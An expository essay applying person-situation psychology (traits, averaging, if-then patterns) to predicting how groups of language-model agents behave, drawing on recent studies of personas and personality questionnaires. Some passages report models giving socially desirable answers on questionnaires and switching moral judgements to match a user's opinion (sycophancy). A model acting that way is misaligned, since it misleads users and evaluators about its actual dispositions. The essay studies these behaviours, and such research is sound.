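# Predicting the Collective Behaviour of Language-Model Agents from Dispositions and Situations

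## The person-situation debate and how language-model agents are built

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text describing its circumstances, chooses actions and may keep a memory of what has happened. People run these agents alone and, increasingly, in groups. Anyone running a group would like to predict what it will do. One approach is to find out how each agent tends to behave and predict the group's behaviour from that. Another is to predict it from the agents' circumstances, such as the task, the rules and what the other agents are doing.

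A developer might write instructions describing each of ten agents as agreeable, then have them draw on a shared budget over several rounds. Predicting that they will cooperate requires two inferences, one from the description to what a single agent does, and another from what each agent does to what the ten do together. Psychologists argued about the first inference, in people, for much of the twentieth century. Their argument is a good place to begin because it produced numerical estimates.

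### Traits and the .30 ceiling

In 1936 the psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote the relation as B = f(P, E), meaning that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment. Later writers often replace E with S, for situation. The formula does not specify f, and much of the later debate is about which form it takes. It could be a sum of separate contributions from the person and the situation, or a function in which the same situation pushes two people in opposite directions.

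On the person's side psychologists put traits, which are dispositions: tendencies to respond in a certain way that persist across situations. The standard set is the Big Five. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, traces it to a 1936 attempt by Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert to reduce the trait adjectives of everyday English to a manageable list. Later researchers applied factor analysis, a method that groups together items whose scores rise and fall together, and kept arriving at five broad dimensions. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* gives compact definitions:

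| Trait | Tendency to be |
|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, curious, fond of variety and of art |
| Conscientiousness | competent, orderly, dutiful, self-disciplined |
| Extraversion | gregarious, assertive, energetic, talkative |
| Agreeableness | trustful, altruistic, modest, warm |
| Neuroticism | anxious, angry, depressed, self-conscious, impulsive |

A typical questionnaire has 60 items, twelve per trait, and a person's score on a trait is the average of the twelve answers.

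But trait scores predicted people's behaviour poorly. Theodore Newcomb had found this in the 1920s, when he kept daily records on 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to look for extraverts and introverts. The average correlation between a boy's behaviour in one situation and in another was about .14. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

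Walter Mischel generalised the problem in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Reviewing the literature, he coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers almost always found when they compared a questionnaire score with anything other than another questionnaire. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so a questionnaire score that correlates at .30 with behaviour accounts for 9% of the variance in that behaviour.

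The best-known effects of situations are about the same size as those of traits, so this doesn't show that situations are what really matter, as many readers concluded. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, describes how David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of classic experiments on situations to the same scale. The number of bystanders correlated −.38 with helping. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the isolation of the victim correlated .42 with obedience, and the closeness of the authority figure .36. A broad review of social-psychological experiments put the typical effect at .21. The ceiling on trait correlations, which Richard Nisbett later raised to .40, is therefore about as high as the classic situational effects. A correlation of .40 also lets a forecaster predict a two-way outcome correctly about 70% of the time, compared with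 50% by guessing.

This evidence counters the claim that traits predict behaviour less well than situations do. Neither predicts a single act well, though, since a correlation of .40 leaves 84% of the variance unexplained.

### What averaging buys

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a trait is supposed to be a broad tendency, so one instance of behaviour is a bad test of it, just as one question is a bad examination. Averaging behaviour over many occasions cancels out the accidents of each one.

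A formula from the early twentieth century, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the gain. Treat each observation as a steady part belonging to the person plus a part belonging to the occasion, and suppose the occasional parts are independent of each other. If single occasions correlate at r, the steady part makes up a share r of the variance and the occasional part 1 − r. Averaging over k occasions leaves the steady part alone and divides the variance of the other by k. The reliability of the average, which is the correlation to expect between two such averages, is then

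r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = .30 and k = 20, the reliability is 6/6.7, or about .90. The average of twenty observations would hardly change if someone collected twenty more, even though each observation is a very weak measure on its own.

Epstein's data fit the formula. In one of his studies, as Krahé reports it, people recorded their emotions daily for a month. Reports of pleasant emotions on the first day correlated .36 with those on the second. When Epstein averaged all the odd days and all the even days, the two averages correlated .88. The formula predicts .89 for r = .36 and fifteen days. But reliability for pleasant emotions ranged from .13 to .95 across participants, so some people's averages are unsteady even after a month.

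The formula is easy to over-read. It says that *averages* are predictable, and it leaves the single act where it was. If the steady part is 30% of the variance on one occasion, then someone who knew a person's long-run average perfectly would still miss the other 70% when predicting what that person does next. The correlation between the true average and one act is the square root of .30, about .55. (This .30 is a correlation between two samples of the same behaviour, so it is itself a variance share. Mischel's .30 was a correlation between a questionnaire and behaviour, which has to be squared.)

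Researchers also disagreed about what averaging improves. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) distinguishes stability, the agreement between two periods, from consistency, the agreement between two situations. Mischel and Philip Peake argued that averaging improves stability much more than consistency, using observations of how conscientious and friendly students at Carleton College were. Two later reanalyses of the same data found substantially higher consistency than Mischel and Peake had. Diener and Larsen's own study found that the responses most stable over time were also the most consistent across situations, though consistency was usually somewhat lower. Krahé's interpretation is that averaging improves both, which seems fair, but the difference between them matters in practice. Twenty observations of an agent in one kind of task give a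 good estimate of its average in that task, but a much poorer estimate of its behaviour in another.

### Variation within the person

Averaging treats variation in a person's behaviour as noise. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare this to studying climate and ignoring weather. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it isn't enough to forecast the weather on a given day. Mischel and Shoda suspected that part of the variation followed if-then patterns, which link particular situations to particular behaviours and differ from person to person.

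To test the idea, they used another summer camp, where observers followed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The observers recorded how each child reacted to five kinds of event: a peer teasing or provoking, a peer approaching in a friendly way, an adult praising, an adult warning, and an adult imposing a time-out. They then rescaled each child's behaviour against the norm for that event, because teasing makes most children angrier than praise does. This left each child's own profile. One child was more than two standard deviations above the norm for verbal aggression when an adult warned him, but below the norm when a peer approached. Another was most aggressive when a peer approached him.

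If these profiles were noise, a profile from one half of the observations would on average be unrelated to the profile from the other half. The average correlations were .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk, all statistically distinguishable from zero. The if-then patterns therefore exist, but they are fairly weak, as Funder (2009) points out in *Persons, behaviors and situations*. He cites a 2008 study in which people's average levels had a stability of around .80 and their if-then signatures only about .30, close to the figure that had embarrassed trait psychologists in 1968. The signatures' stability is low partly because a signature is what remains after the average is removed, and such remainders are hard to measure well.

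In William Fleeson's studies, several times a day for weeks, people rated from 1 to 7 how extraverted, agreeable and so on they were being at that moment. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), he reports that a typical person varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages varied from each other. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at about .9 with their averages for another, which he calls among the highest correlations in psychology.

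Those two findings are compatible, as the Spearman-Brown formula shows. Later diary studies report how much of the variance lies between people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites values of .18 to .33 for the Big Five, and *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?*, with over 900 participants across six days, found .16 for extraversion and .26 for agreeableness. If people file five reports a day for a week, a between-person share of .18 to .33 yields weekly averages with a reliability of .88 to .95, in the range Fleeson found. The share varies between studies, however. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* it was .31 to .55 for behaviours and higher still for inner experiences.

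By then most participants in the debate had agreed on interactionism, the view that behaviour depends jointly on persons and situations, including how particular persons respond to particular situations. Funder dates the end of the serious argument to decades before 2009 and cites a 1988 article he wrote with Douglas Kenrick. Two later theories make interactionism more precise.

Whole trait theory, by Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme, has a descriptive half and an explanatory half. The University of Chicago's *Whole trait theory* summarises the descriptive half as the view that a trait is a distribution of momentary states, so an agreeable person is one whose states cluster towards the agreeable end. The explanatory half covers the mechanisms that produce each state, such as the person's goals and interpretation of the situation.

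Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and his colleagues developed, is a measurement model. It splits an observed score Y into three uncorrelated parts,

Y = T + O + e,

where T is the person's trait, O is the deviation due to the occasion (the situation, and that person's particular response to it) and e is measurement error. Dividing the variance of T by the variance of Y gives the share due to the stable person, and doing the same with O gives the share due to the occasion. The model keeps real change apart from error, which Epstein's averaging lumps together. But one measurement per occasion cannot separate O from e. A researcher needs at least two measures on each of several occasions.

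### Strong situations, weak situations and trait activation

A variance share always describes a particular set of people in a particular set of situations, and changing either set changes the number. In the examples from Macmillan's *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, almost everyone looks sombre at a funeral and almost everyone shakes in an earthquake. A researcher who observed people only at funerals would find almost no differences between them and might conclude that personality is a myth. Mischel calls this a strong situation. It is highly structured and gives unambiguous cues about the right response, so nearly everyone behaves similarly. A weak situation leaves the choice open, so people's dispositions have more influence on what they do.

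Trait activation is the idea that people express a trait when the situation is relevant to it. Even a weak situation, which leaves people free to act as they like, may give them little chance to show a particular trait. For example, choosing a seat in an empty cinema reveals little about anyone's agreeableness. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, describe traits in this way, as potentials that people express when the context activates goals relevant to the trait.

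The way a trait is expressed also changes with the situation. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) give the example of agreeableness appearing as emotional reassurance in one situation and as cooperative compromise in another. In the case of the ten agents and their budget, if the software rejects any request above a tenth of the pot, the situation is strong and the word "agreeable" in the instructions will make little difference. If the agents never learn what the others need, agreeable agents have little to respond to. If one agent starts taking too much, agreeableness might appear as sharing or as politely letting that agent continue.

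### The parts of an agent

The person in Lewin's formula is a human being, with a body and a past, and is harder to separate into components than the corresponding part of a language-model agent.

The core of a language-model agent is its base model, the trained network that runs it. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026), which argues for bringing the person-situation debate to groups of agents, describes the usual training sequence. Developers first pretrain the network to predict a very large amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it further on human judgements of its outputs. All this happens before the agent interacts with anyone. The network's weights stay fixed while the agent acts, so it can learn only from the text in its input, which researchers call in-context learning.

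On an agent's turn, the surrounding program typically begins by assembling a block of text. In many designs, this text starts with a persona, a written description of a character or its traits. The prompts of Han and colleagues are typical: "You are a highly extroverted person: energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic". The task and its rules follow, then whatever the program retrieves from the agent's memory, the stored record of its past interactions, and then the latest messages from other agents. The base model turns this text into probabilities for what comes next, and the program usually draws from those probabilities at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. The program then carries out the action, passes on any message and adds an entry to the memory.

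Sorting these parts into person and situation is partly a matter of convention. The base model belongs with the person, and the task and incoming messages belong with the situation. Memory is harder to classify, because it consists of past situations that the agent carries into each new one. The persona normally counts as part of the person, since experimenters hold it fixed while they vary the rest. Unlike a human temperament, however, it is a few lines of text in the same input as the task and messages, and a long argument with another agent may outweigh it. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a persona produces a disposition, meaning a tendency that persists across situations, rather than infer it from the prompt.

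If-then patterns should be much easier to measure in language-model agents than in people. Mischel and Shoda needed 167 hours of observation per child to get profiles with a stability of .47 at best. With an agent, a researcher can run the same situation a thousand times, wipe the agent's memory after each run, and change one message to see what difference it makes.

The human figures also carry over badly to language-model agents because the whole debate about people concerns differences between individuals. In an example from W. W. Norton's chapter, the most talkative person at a party will probably be the most talkative one in a queue, even though everybody talks less in a queue. Correlations capture only that kind of ranking. Ten agents may well be copies of one base model with identical personas, which leaves hardly any ranking to preserve. A tendency that all ten share, such as agreeing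 with the last speaker, would add nothing to a trait correlation but could still determine everything the group does.

### From the members to the group

Even if the first inference succeeds and the developer knows exactly how each agent behaves on average, the second inference can still fail. Knowing how individual members behave is not by itself enough to predict how the group will behave, which social scientists call the micro-to-macro problem. Ferrarotti and colleagues capture the reason in their formal description of interacting agents. Each agent has a function that turns what it observes and what it hears from others into an internal state. A second function, for the whole group, turns all the agents' states into what each agent hears next. In each round, every agent's output therefore becomes part of the other agents' situation.

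In an invented example, a "flat" agent cooperates half the time, whatever the others do. A "steep" agent cooperates 90% of the time if most of the others cooperated in the last round, and 10% of the time if most did not. If each is tested alone and shown a cooperative majority in half the trials and an uncooperative one in the other half, both cooperate in 50% of trials. Their average behaviour, which Epstein's method measures well, is therefore the same.

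If 101 flat agents form a group and each chooses by coin toss in the first round, the share cooperating stays near 50%, usually within ten points. If 101 steep agents do the same, the first round produces a small majority by chance, the next round enlarges it, and the group settles at about 90% or about 10% cooperation. The average over many steep groups is still 50%, but after the first few rounds hardly any single group is near that.

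The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that chance effects on each occasion are independent, so that they cancel. Agents that respond to one another break this assumption, because a chance effect on one agent changes what the next agent sees, and the effects add up. The steep agents differed from the flat ones in their response function, the measured probability that an agent acts in a certain way given what it sees the others do. This is an if-then pattern of the kind Mischel and Shoda looked for in children, and a score for average agreeableness leaves it out. Even a forecaster who knew the response function could predict only that a steep group would end up at one extreme or the other, because which one depends on chance in the first round.

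## The proposal to apply person-situation theory to groups of AI agents

In their January 2026 proposal, Ferrarotti and colleagues note that language-model agents gain a great deal of social knowledge from their training text, which is full of people bargaining, apologising and obeying orders. Because the agents' weights are then fixed, they keep what they learn from each other only while it remains in their input. Ferrarotti and colleagues treat the trained knowledge as the person and the interaction as the situation, and argue that a theory of groups must combine the two.

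The proposal contrasts language-model agents with those in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the source of most earlier theory about artificial agents that learn together. Reinforcement-learning agents start with almost no knowledge and adjust their weights by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. To get them to cooperate, a designer has to define a reward that increases when they do. The designer of a language-model agent can ask for cooperation in a sentence, though the agent may not comply.

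In reinforcement learning, researchers have to explain how an agent comes to copy its neighbour. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite Borsa and colleagues (2019), in which an agent with no built-in tendency to imitate learned to exploit the effects of a teacher's actions when their rewards were correlated. A language-model agent that copies its neighbour may just be repeating a habit from its training text, and watching the group won't show whether the interaction produced the copying. The usual reinforcement-learning benchmarks measure total reward and speed of convergence, so they do little to distinguish these two explanations.

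Ferrarotti and colleagues accept that the individual actions of language-model agents come from training, but they expect the behaviour of the whole group to be new. They call this second-order emergence, and they expect such behaviour to disappear when an agent moves to a new context without its records.

In reinforcement learning, each agent faces others whose behaviour changes as they learn. Ferrarotti and colleagues call this problem less central for agents with fixed weights, but the contrast seems overstated. An agent with fixed weights still acts differently when its input changes, so its neighbours face changing behaviour too.

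### The formal model

In symbols, each agent i has a function

fᵢ : Dᵢ × Eᵢ → Hᵢ

from social information Dᵢ and observations of the environment Eᵢ to internal states Hᵢ. The exchange function, which turns all n agents' states at time t into what each hears next, is

φₜ : H₁ × … × Hₙ → D₁ × … × Dₙ

One round of interaction is then

(d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1)) = φₜ(h₁(t), …, hₙ(t))

hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1)).

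For the ten agents with a shared budget, hᵢ could be how much agent i intends to withdraw, eᵢ the balance it sees, and dᵢ the list of all agents' latest withdrawals. The exchange function also determines which agents receive information from which others. If agent 2 never sees agent 1's withdrawals, h₁ has no influence on d₂.

The agent's previous state does not appear in fᵢ, so the agent's past can affect it only through dᵢ, which Ferrarotti and colleagues define to include both the agent's own actions and those it has witnessed. Memory is therefore one more kind of incoming information, which suits an agent whose memory is text.

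To make predictions with the equations, a forecaster has to measure fᵢ and specify φₜ, because the equations alone fit almost any collection of things that exchange signals, including a group of reinforcement learners. For a reinforcement learner, fᵢ would change during the interaction, while for a language model it would stay fixed. The functions as written return a single state, so for agents that choose partly at random, the forecaster would need a version of fᵢ that returns probabilities.

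### Borrowings from sociology

Ferrarotti and colleagues also map three classic sociological theories onto AI agents. George Herbert Mead (1934) divided the self into a "me", the attitudes a person has absorbed from the community, and an "I", the spontaneous response to the moment. In their mapping, the "me" is the agent's trained knowledge and the "I" is the response it generates. Charles Cooley (1902) held that people form a picture of themselves from how they imagine others judge them. The counterpart in an agent is its adjustment to the social situation it reads. Erving Goffman (1959) described social life as theatre. An agent playing a persona corresponds to the performance on stage, and the knowledge in its weights corresponds to a repertoire kept backstage.

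Mead's terms add no prediction, since everyone already knew that a trained network generates responses. Cooley's idea does suggest an experiment, which is to change how agents appear to one another and see whether they behave differently. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which seven different models discussed a fictional project in a group chat, either under neutral labels such as "Agent-A" or under their real model names. With real names, the average similarity between their behavioural profiles rose from .56 to .77, where 1 means an identical mix of behaviours. Cooley's idea didn't predict this rise, because it could have explained a fall equally well. A follower of Cooley might expect distinctive names to make the agents more distinct, but could also explain the rise by saying that every name reflected the same image, that of a technical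 system, and the messages did become more technical.

Goffman's theatre metaphor comes closest to being useful. It implies that the performance stops when someone takes the script away, but it doesn't specify what happens next, because a repertoire of roles doesn't determine which character the actor will play. The persona selection model from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is more specific. It compares the network to an actor or author and the AI assistant to one of the characters. If the assistant is also the default character, an agent that loses its persona should revert to the assistant.

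### Three candidates for the person

The formal model does not specify where a persona belongs. A developer could treat "you are agreeable" as part of fᵢ, because it shapes every response, or as part of the input, because it is text given to the network. In the tests they propose, Ferrarotti and colleagues count prompt context and interaction history as part of the situation, and only trained knowledge, model scale and alignment as part of the person. By that rule a persona is part of the situation, but most experimenters treat it as part of the person.

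This choice can change what a result means. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports an experiment that crossed ten personas with three narratives framing the agent's task. The narrative explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in how agents gathered information as the persona did. This shows that the situation mattered more than the person only if the persona counts as part of the person. If the persona is part of the situation, the experiment compared two parts of a prompt and varied the person only by repeating the test on several models.

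Philosophers ask a related question about what the individual is in a conversation with a language model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that a standard reason for rejecting the model itself as the individual is that it behaves very differently across contexts. They defend the model as it runs in a single conversation, and add two candidates that involve personas. Engineers sometimes define the agent differently. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), the agent consists of its identity, memory and code, and its owner can replace the model.

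These are mainly answers about identity, and a forecaster needs something slightly different. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* itself grants that the model shapes current behaviour, so an agent could count as the same one after a change of model and still act differently. For prediction, the useful test is to change one component, hold everything else fixed and see whether the tendency survives:

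| If the tendency comes from | Persona removed | Model swapped | Memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| the base model | it stays | it may change | it stays |
| the persona | it goes | it stays | it stays |
| the memory | it stays | it stays | it goes |

An actual agent may not keep the same dispositions throughout its use. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Paul's software put the persona into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions, when a session began but left it out when the session resumed, though the conversation history stayed intact. In 37 of 40 sessions that reproduced this fault, the agent failed visibly after automated check-in messages, for example by treating Paul as somebody else. When the persona was present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed.

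The results so far fit the persona row. But when a conversation with a human that made many references to the persona came before the gap, none of 20 sessions showed the confusion about identity, so the history could maintain the persona for a while. The persona returned in every session in which Fraile Navarro restored the text. The unanchored agents mostly identified themselves as Claude, as the persona selection model would suggest. The evidence covers one model and one persona, and it concerns which character the agent speaks as. An agent that misidentifies itself could still be just as cooperative.

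For choices, the better evidence comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*. They turned 40 stories into simulations, had six models play the characters, and removed the persona at each of 3,846 decision points to see what the model would do without it. They write the probability of action a, given persona c and history h, as

π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | h) × w(a | h),

where q is how strongly the persona calls for the action and w is how willing the model is to produce it anyway. Suppose a model left to itself would hold back 80% of the time and press its case 20% of the time, and the persona favours pressing by three to one. The products are .8 and .6, so the character still holds back in 57% of cases. The persona has more than doubled the rate of pressing without making it the usual choice.

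In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default behaviour was already consistent with the persona. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the agent acted, while the agent stayed in character, at 16% to 18% of points under five models and at 7% under Gemini. A persona can therefore look very effective because the agent acts in character, even when most of that behaviour would have occurred without it.

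Swapping the model does not remove a tendency that all the models share, so a careless experimenter would credit that tendency to the persona. The table does not show that all six models moved the stories towards flatter plots with unresolved conflicts. Only 7 of 240 simulations ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. GPT simulations without personas drifted the same way.

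There is less evidence on the effects of wiping an agent's memory. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes a familiar failure in which software condenses a long conversation and the assistant then asks something the user answered an hour ago. The paper calls the agents before and after two different entities. This does not distinguish lost information from a lost disposition, which matters for prediction because an agent that forgets who cheated it will treat the cheat differently even if its readiness to punish cheats is unchanged. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) proposes causal tests that alter, move or branch an agent's memory, and some experiments on simulated networks swap memories and personas between agents.

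For forecasting, it seems best to record model, persona and memory as separate factors rather than look for the one true "person". "The agent is cooperative" then describes a particular combination of the three, and a developer who plans to change the model knows which part of the claim to retest.

### Whether these groups are multi-agent systems

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) doubt that most groups of language models qualify as "multi-agent systems", a term computer scientists have used since the 1980s. Developers train the models to answer users, not to interact with each other, and then script their cooperation through prompts or a central controller. The environments are mostly text, built around what a language model can read. The agents usually take turns or run in parallel, whereas independent agents act at unpredictable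 moments and can interrupt one another. Researchers also often claim emergent behaviour without measuring it. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers that mention such behaviour and found only a few with clear metrics.

They recommend training models on cooperation and competition from the start. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that social training is one of several design choices, and that influence spreads through a group with or without it.

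The reply works for groups whose members influence each other, but La Malfa and colleagues point out that several supposed multi-agent systems amount to a majority vote. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, and anyone can calculate this from the individual rate. In the formal model, no agent's state affects what another agent receives, so there is no interaction for an interactionist theory to explain. The point about turn-taking also limits the reply, because if a programmer decides who speaks first, an experimenter may attribute the effects of that decision to the agents.

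In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for what counts as a society. They require individual objectives that can conflict, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population with sustained interaction, and conclude that no existing system has all four. By this standard, a planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one program are a single unit with three roles. That may be the right use of the word "society", but a small team can still be hard to predict. The two-step inference from persona to agent and from agent to group applies to small teams as well as large populations.

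Ferrarotti and colleagues also respond to the objection that language-model agents still fail at simple tasks. They treat the failures as data, since someone has to work out whether a group failed because of its members or how they coordinated.

### Whether models trained alike behave alike

If training makes all models respond in much the same way, there may be no differences between agents for a theory of persons to study. Evidence that models respond alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers per model to each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above .8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between .71 and .82.

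Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores lack a proper comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs also exceed .8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed .8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In a new sample from 15 models, about 80% of 750 metaphors for time involved a river. Models therefore repeat themselves and each other, but nobody has yet measured whether people given the same requests repeat themselves less. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

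Ferrarotti and colleagues accept that models may converge in isolation but think convergence is much less plausible when they interact. They argue that if uniformity were inevitable, groups would not reach such different conventions and degrees of polarisation. But groups can differ even when their members are alike. The steep agents in the earlier example were identical, yet one group could settle at 90% cooperation and another at 10%. Differences between groups are therefore not evidence that their members differ. In experiments with coordination games, some groups have even shown a collective bias that their members do not show alone.

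El Kandoussi's group chats are a more direct test of how alike agents are. Eight copies of one Llama model had an average profile similarity of .85, compared with .56 for the mixed group, so models from different developers behaved differently. Those differences depended on a two-line system prompt that gave each agent its label and listed the other agents. Removing only the list left similarity at .56, but removing the whole prompt raised it to .89. This resembles trait activation in people.

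The data give weaker support to El Kandoussi's further conclusion that the profiles emerge from interaction. El Kandoussi considers this proven because the coded behaviours appeared in 64.3% of messages in groups and 4.2% when each agent worked alone. But several of the behaviours, such as agreeing with others or taking the lead, require other people or agents, so their absence in isolation follows largely from their definition. The models may already have had different tendencies that appear only when others are present.

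Similarity among agents mostly makes forecasting easier. A developer with ten copies of one agent can measure a single response function and use it for all ten. The difficulty is then predicting the group's behaviour from that of its members.

### Tests that could fail

The claim that behaviour depends on both person and situation is compatible with every result, so researchers must make it more specific before they can test it. Ferrarotti and colleagues call for interactionist benchmarks that separate the effects of trained knowledge, scale and alignment from those of the prompt and the interaction history, but they do not specify a design. Lee and colleagues ask for test environments in which researchers can adjust one property at a time, and warn that causes are harder to trace in richer environments.

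A workable design would fix in advance which components count as the person. It could measure single agents in all 27 combinations of, say, three base models, three personas and three tasks. If each persona shifted behaviour by the same amount regardless of model and task, the separate effects would add up and the interactionist part of the theory would be unnecessary. *The Story Shapes the Agent* gives some evidence against effects simply adding up, because its personas mattered a great deal within particular narratives but explained little across them.

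In the harder test, researchers would use the single-agent measurements to predict the behaviour of groups they had not yet run. They would make one forecast from each agent's average behaviour and another from its response function and the exchange rule. If the averages predicted the behaviour just as well, the more elaborate theory would be unnecessary for that kind of group. If both forecasts failed, the theory would be missing something important, such as a change in how agents respond after a long history.

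The unit of analysis in such a test is the group, because ten agents that influence one another do not provide ten independent observations, and changing one agent's persona changes the input to the other nine. Researchers can account for this influence by replaying the whole group's interaction with one component changed, though they need many replays to average out random choices.

Researchers also need a baseline without interaction. Ferrarotti and colleagues suggest using mutual information, a measure of how much one agent's output reveals about another's, to detect shared norms. But two copies of one model given the same series of tasks will produce related answers even without communicating. Running the same agents on the same tasks with their messages blocked would show how much they agree without interaction.

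## Whether a model's questionnaire answers predict what it does

To predict a group's behaviour from its members, a researcher has to measure each member, and the easiest way is a personality questionnaire. The researcher shows the model a statement about itself, asks how strongly it agrees on a scale of 1 to 5, and repeats this for every item. The Big Five Inventory, a common choice, has 44 items. Some items describe the opposite of the trait they measure, so the researcher reverses those scores before averaging. Because a model's output is partly random, researchers usually ask each question repeatedly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model 300 items 30 times, always in a fresh conversation.

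The resulting scores were very stable, with correlations of at least .965 across runs. But stability doesn't establish predictive validity, which here means that the scores predict what the model does. In people, Big Five scores have some predictive validity. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which they predicted mortality, divorce and occupational attainment.

Unlike a person, who can draw on memories of past behaviour, a model answering a questionnaire in a fresh conversation has no such record in its input. Its answers therefore come from training, which may or may not have made its self-description match its behaviour. *The Personality Trap* (2026) raises the further concern that models treat a questionnaire as an evaluation and present themselves favourably. Contreras cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which answers moved up to 1.2 standard deviations towards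 the socially desirable end as the model saw more items.

### Shaping answers and shaping choices

Much of the optimism about questionnaires comes from a study by Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and collected over half a million answers. According to Contreras's summary, scores from the largest instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) correlated at about .80 to .90 with established human benchmarks. The researchers also found that when they described a personality in the prompt, the text the model then wrote shifted in the expected direction.

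A model told that it is extraverted will write like an extravert. But a developer whose agents share a budget needs to know what the agents will choose to do, and an agent can write warmly while taking most of the money.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested choices directly. They first compared six models before and after instruction training. The trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their Big Five answers varied 40% less. They then gave 12 instruction-tuned models four tasks adapted from psychology:

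| Task | What the model does | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, some with rewards and some with penalties | number of cards |
| Implicit bias | pairs terms for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | how one-sided the pairing is |
| Honesty | answers factual questions, rates its confidence, then rates it again on review | whether confidence matches accuracy and stays consistent |
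| Sycophancy | judges a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion | how often it switches |

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. One model, Qwen3 235B, did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

Han and colleagues also told models that they were agreeable or self-disciplined, and found that the models' questionnaire answers revealed the persona more clearly than their behaviour did. In the main result, a self-rating of agreeableness one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while an equal increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. With other wordings of the persona, the figure for sycophancy rose to at most about 1.4.

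The persona result is the more convincing of the two. In the first test, each model's answers varied only because Han and colleagues changed the temperature (which sets how random the output is), the random seed and a generic system prompt. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, later checked whether repeating the same combination of such settings gives the same trait scores. The correlation between two sessions was no higher than .10 for any Big Five trait. Differences of this kind are almost entirely noise, so they can't predict what a model does.

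### Comparing one model with another

Differences between models are much more stable, so they offer a fairer test. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models using scenarios built directly from 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded each statement as a tendency in giving advice ("I recommend that a person should..."), and a language model then turned it into situations where a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings. Three people checked each scenario, after which 2,262 remained, and ten other people chose the action they preferred in each.

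Each model gave advice 20 times per scenario and had to recommend one of the two actions each time. For the comparison with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues kept only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. The rest were strong situations in Mischel's sense and would hide a model's general leaning.

Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to half of a set of scenarios, though, and different scenarios would have given a different percentage. Better evidence of a mismatch is that ranking the models by their self-ratings often gave a different order from ranking them by their recommendations. When a model agreed more strongly with one statement than another, its recommendations in the matching scenarios did not reliably show the same difference,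 and for some traits the trend was negative.

The models may have behaved too similarly for even an accurate questionnaire to rank them reliably. Even on scenarios that divided people about evenly, an average of at least 83% of ten models from different series chose the same action.

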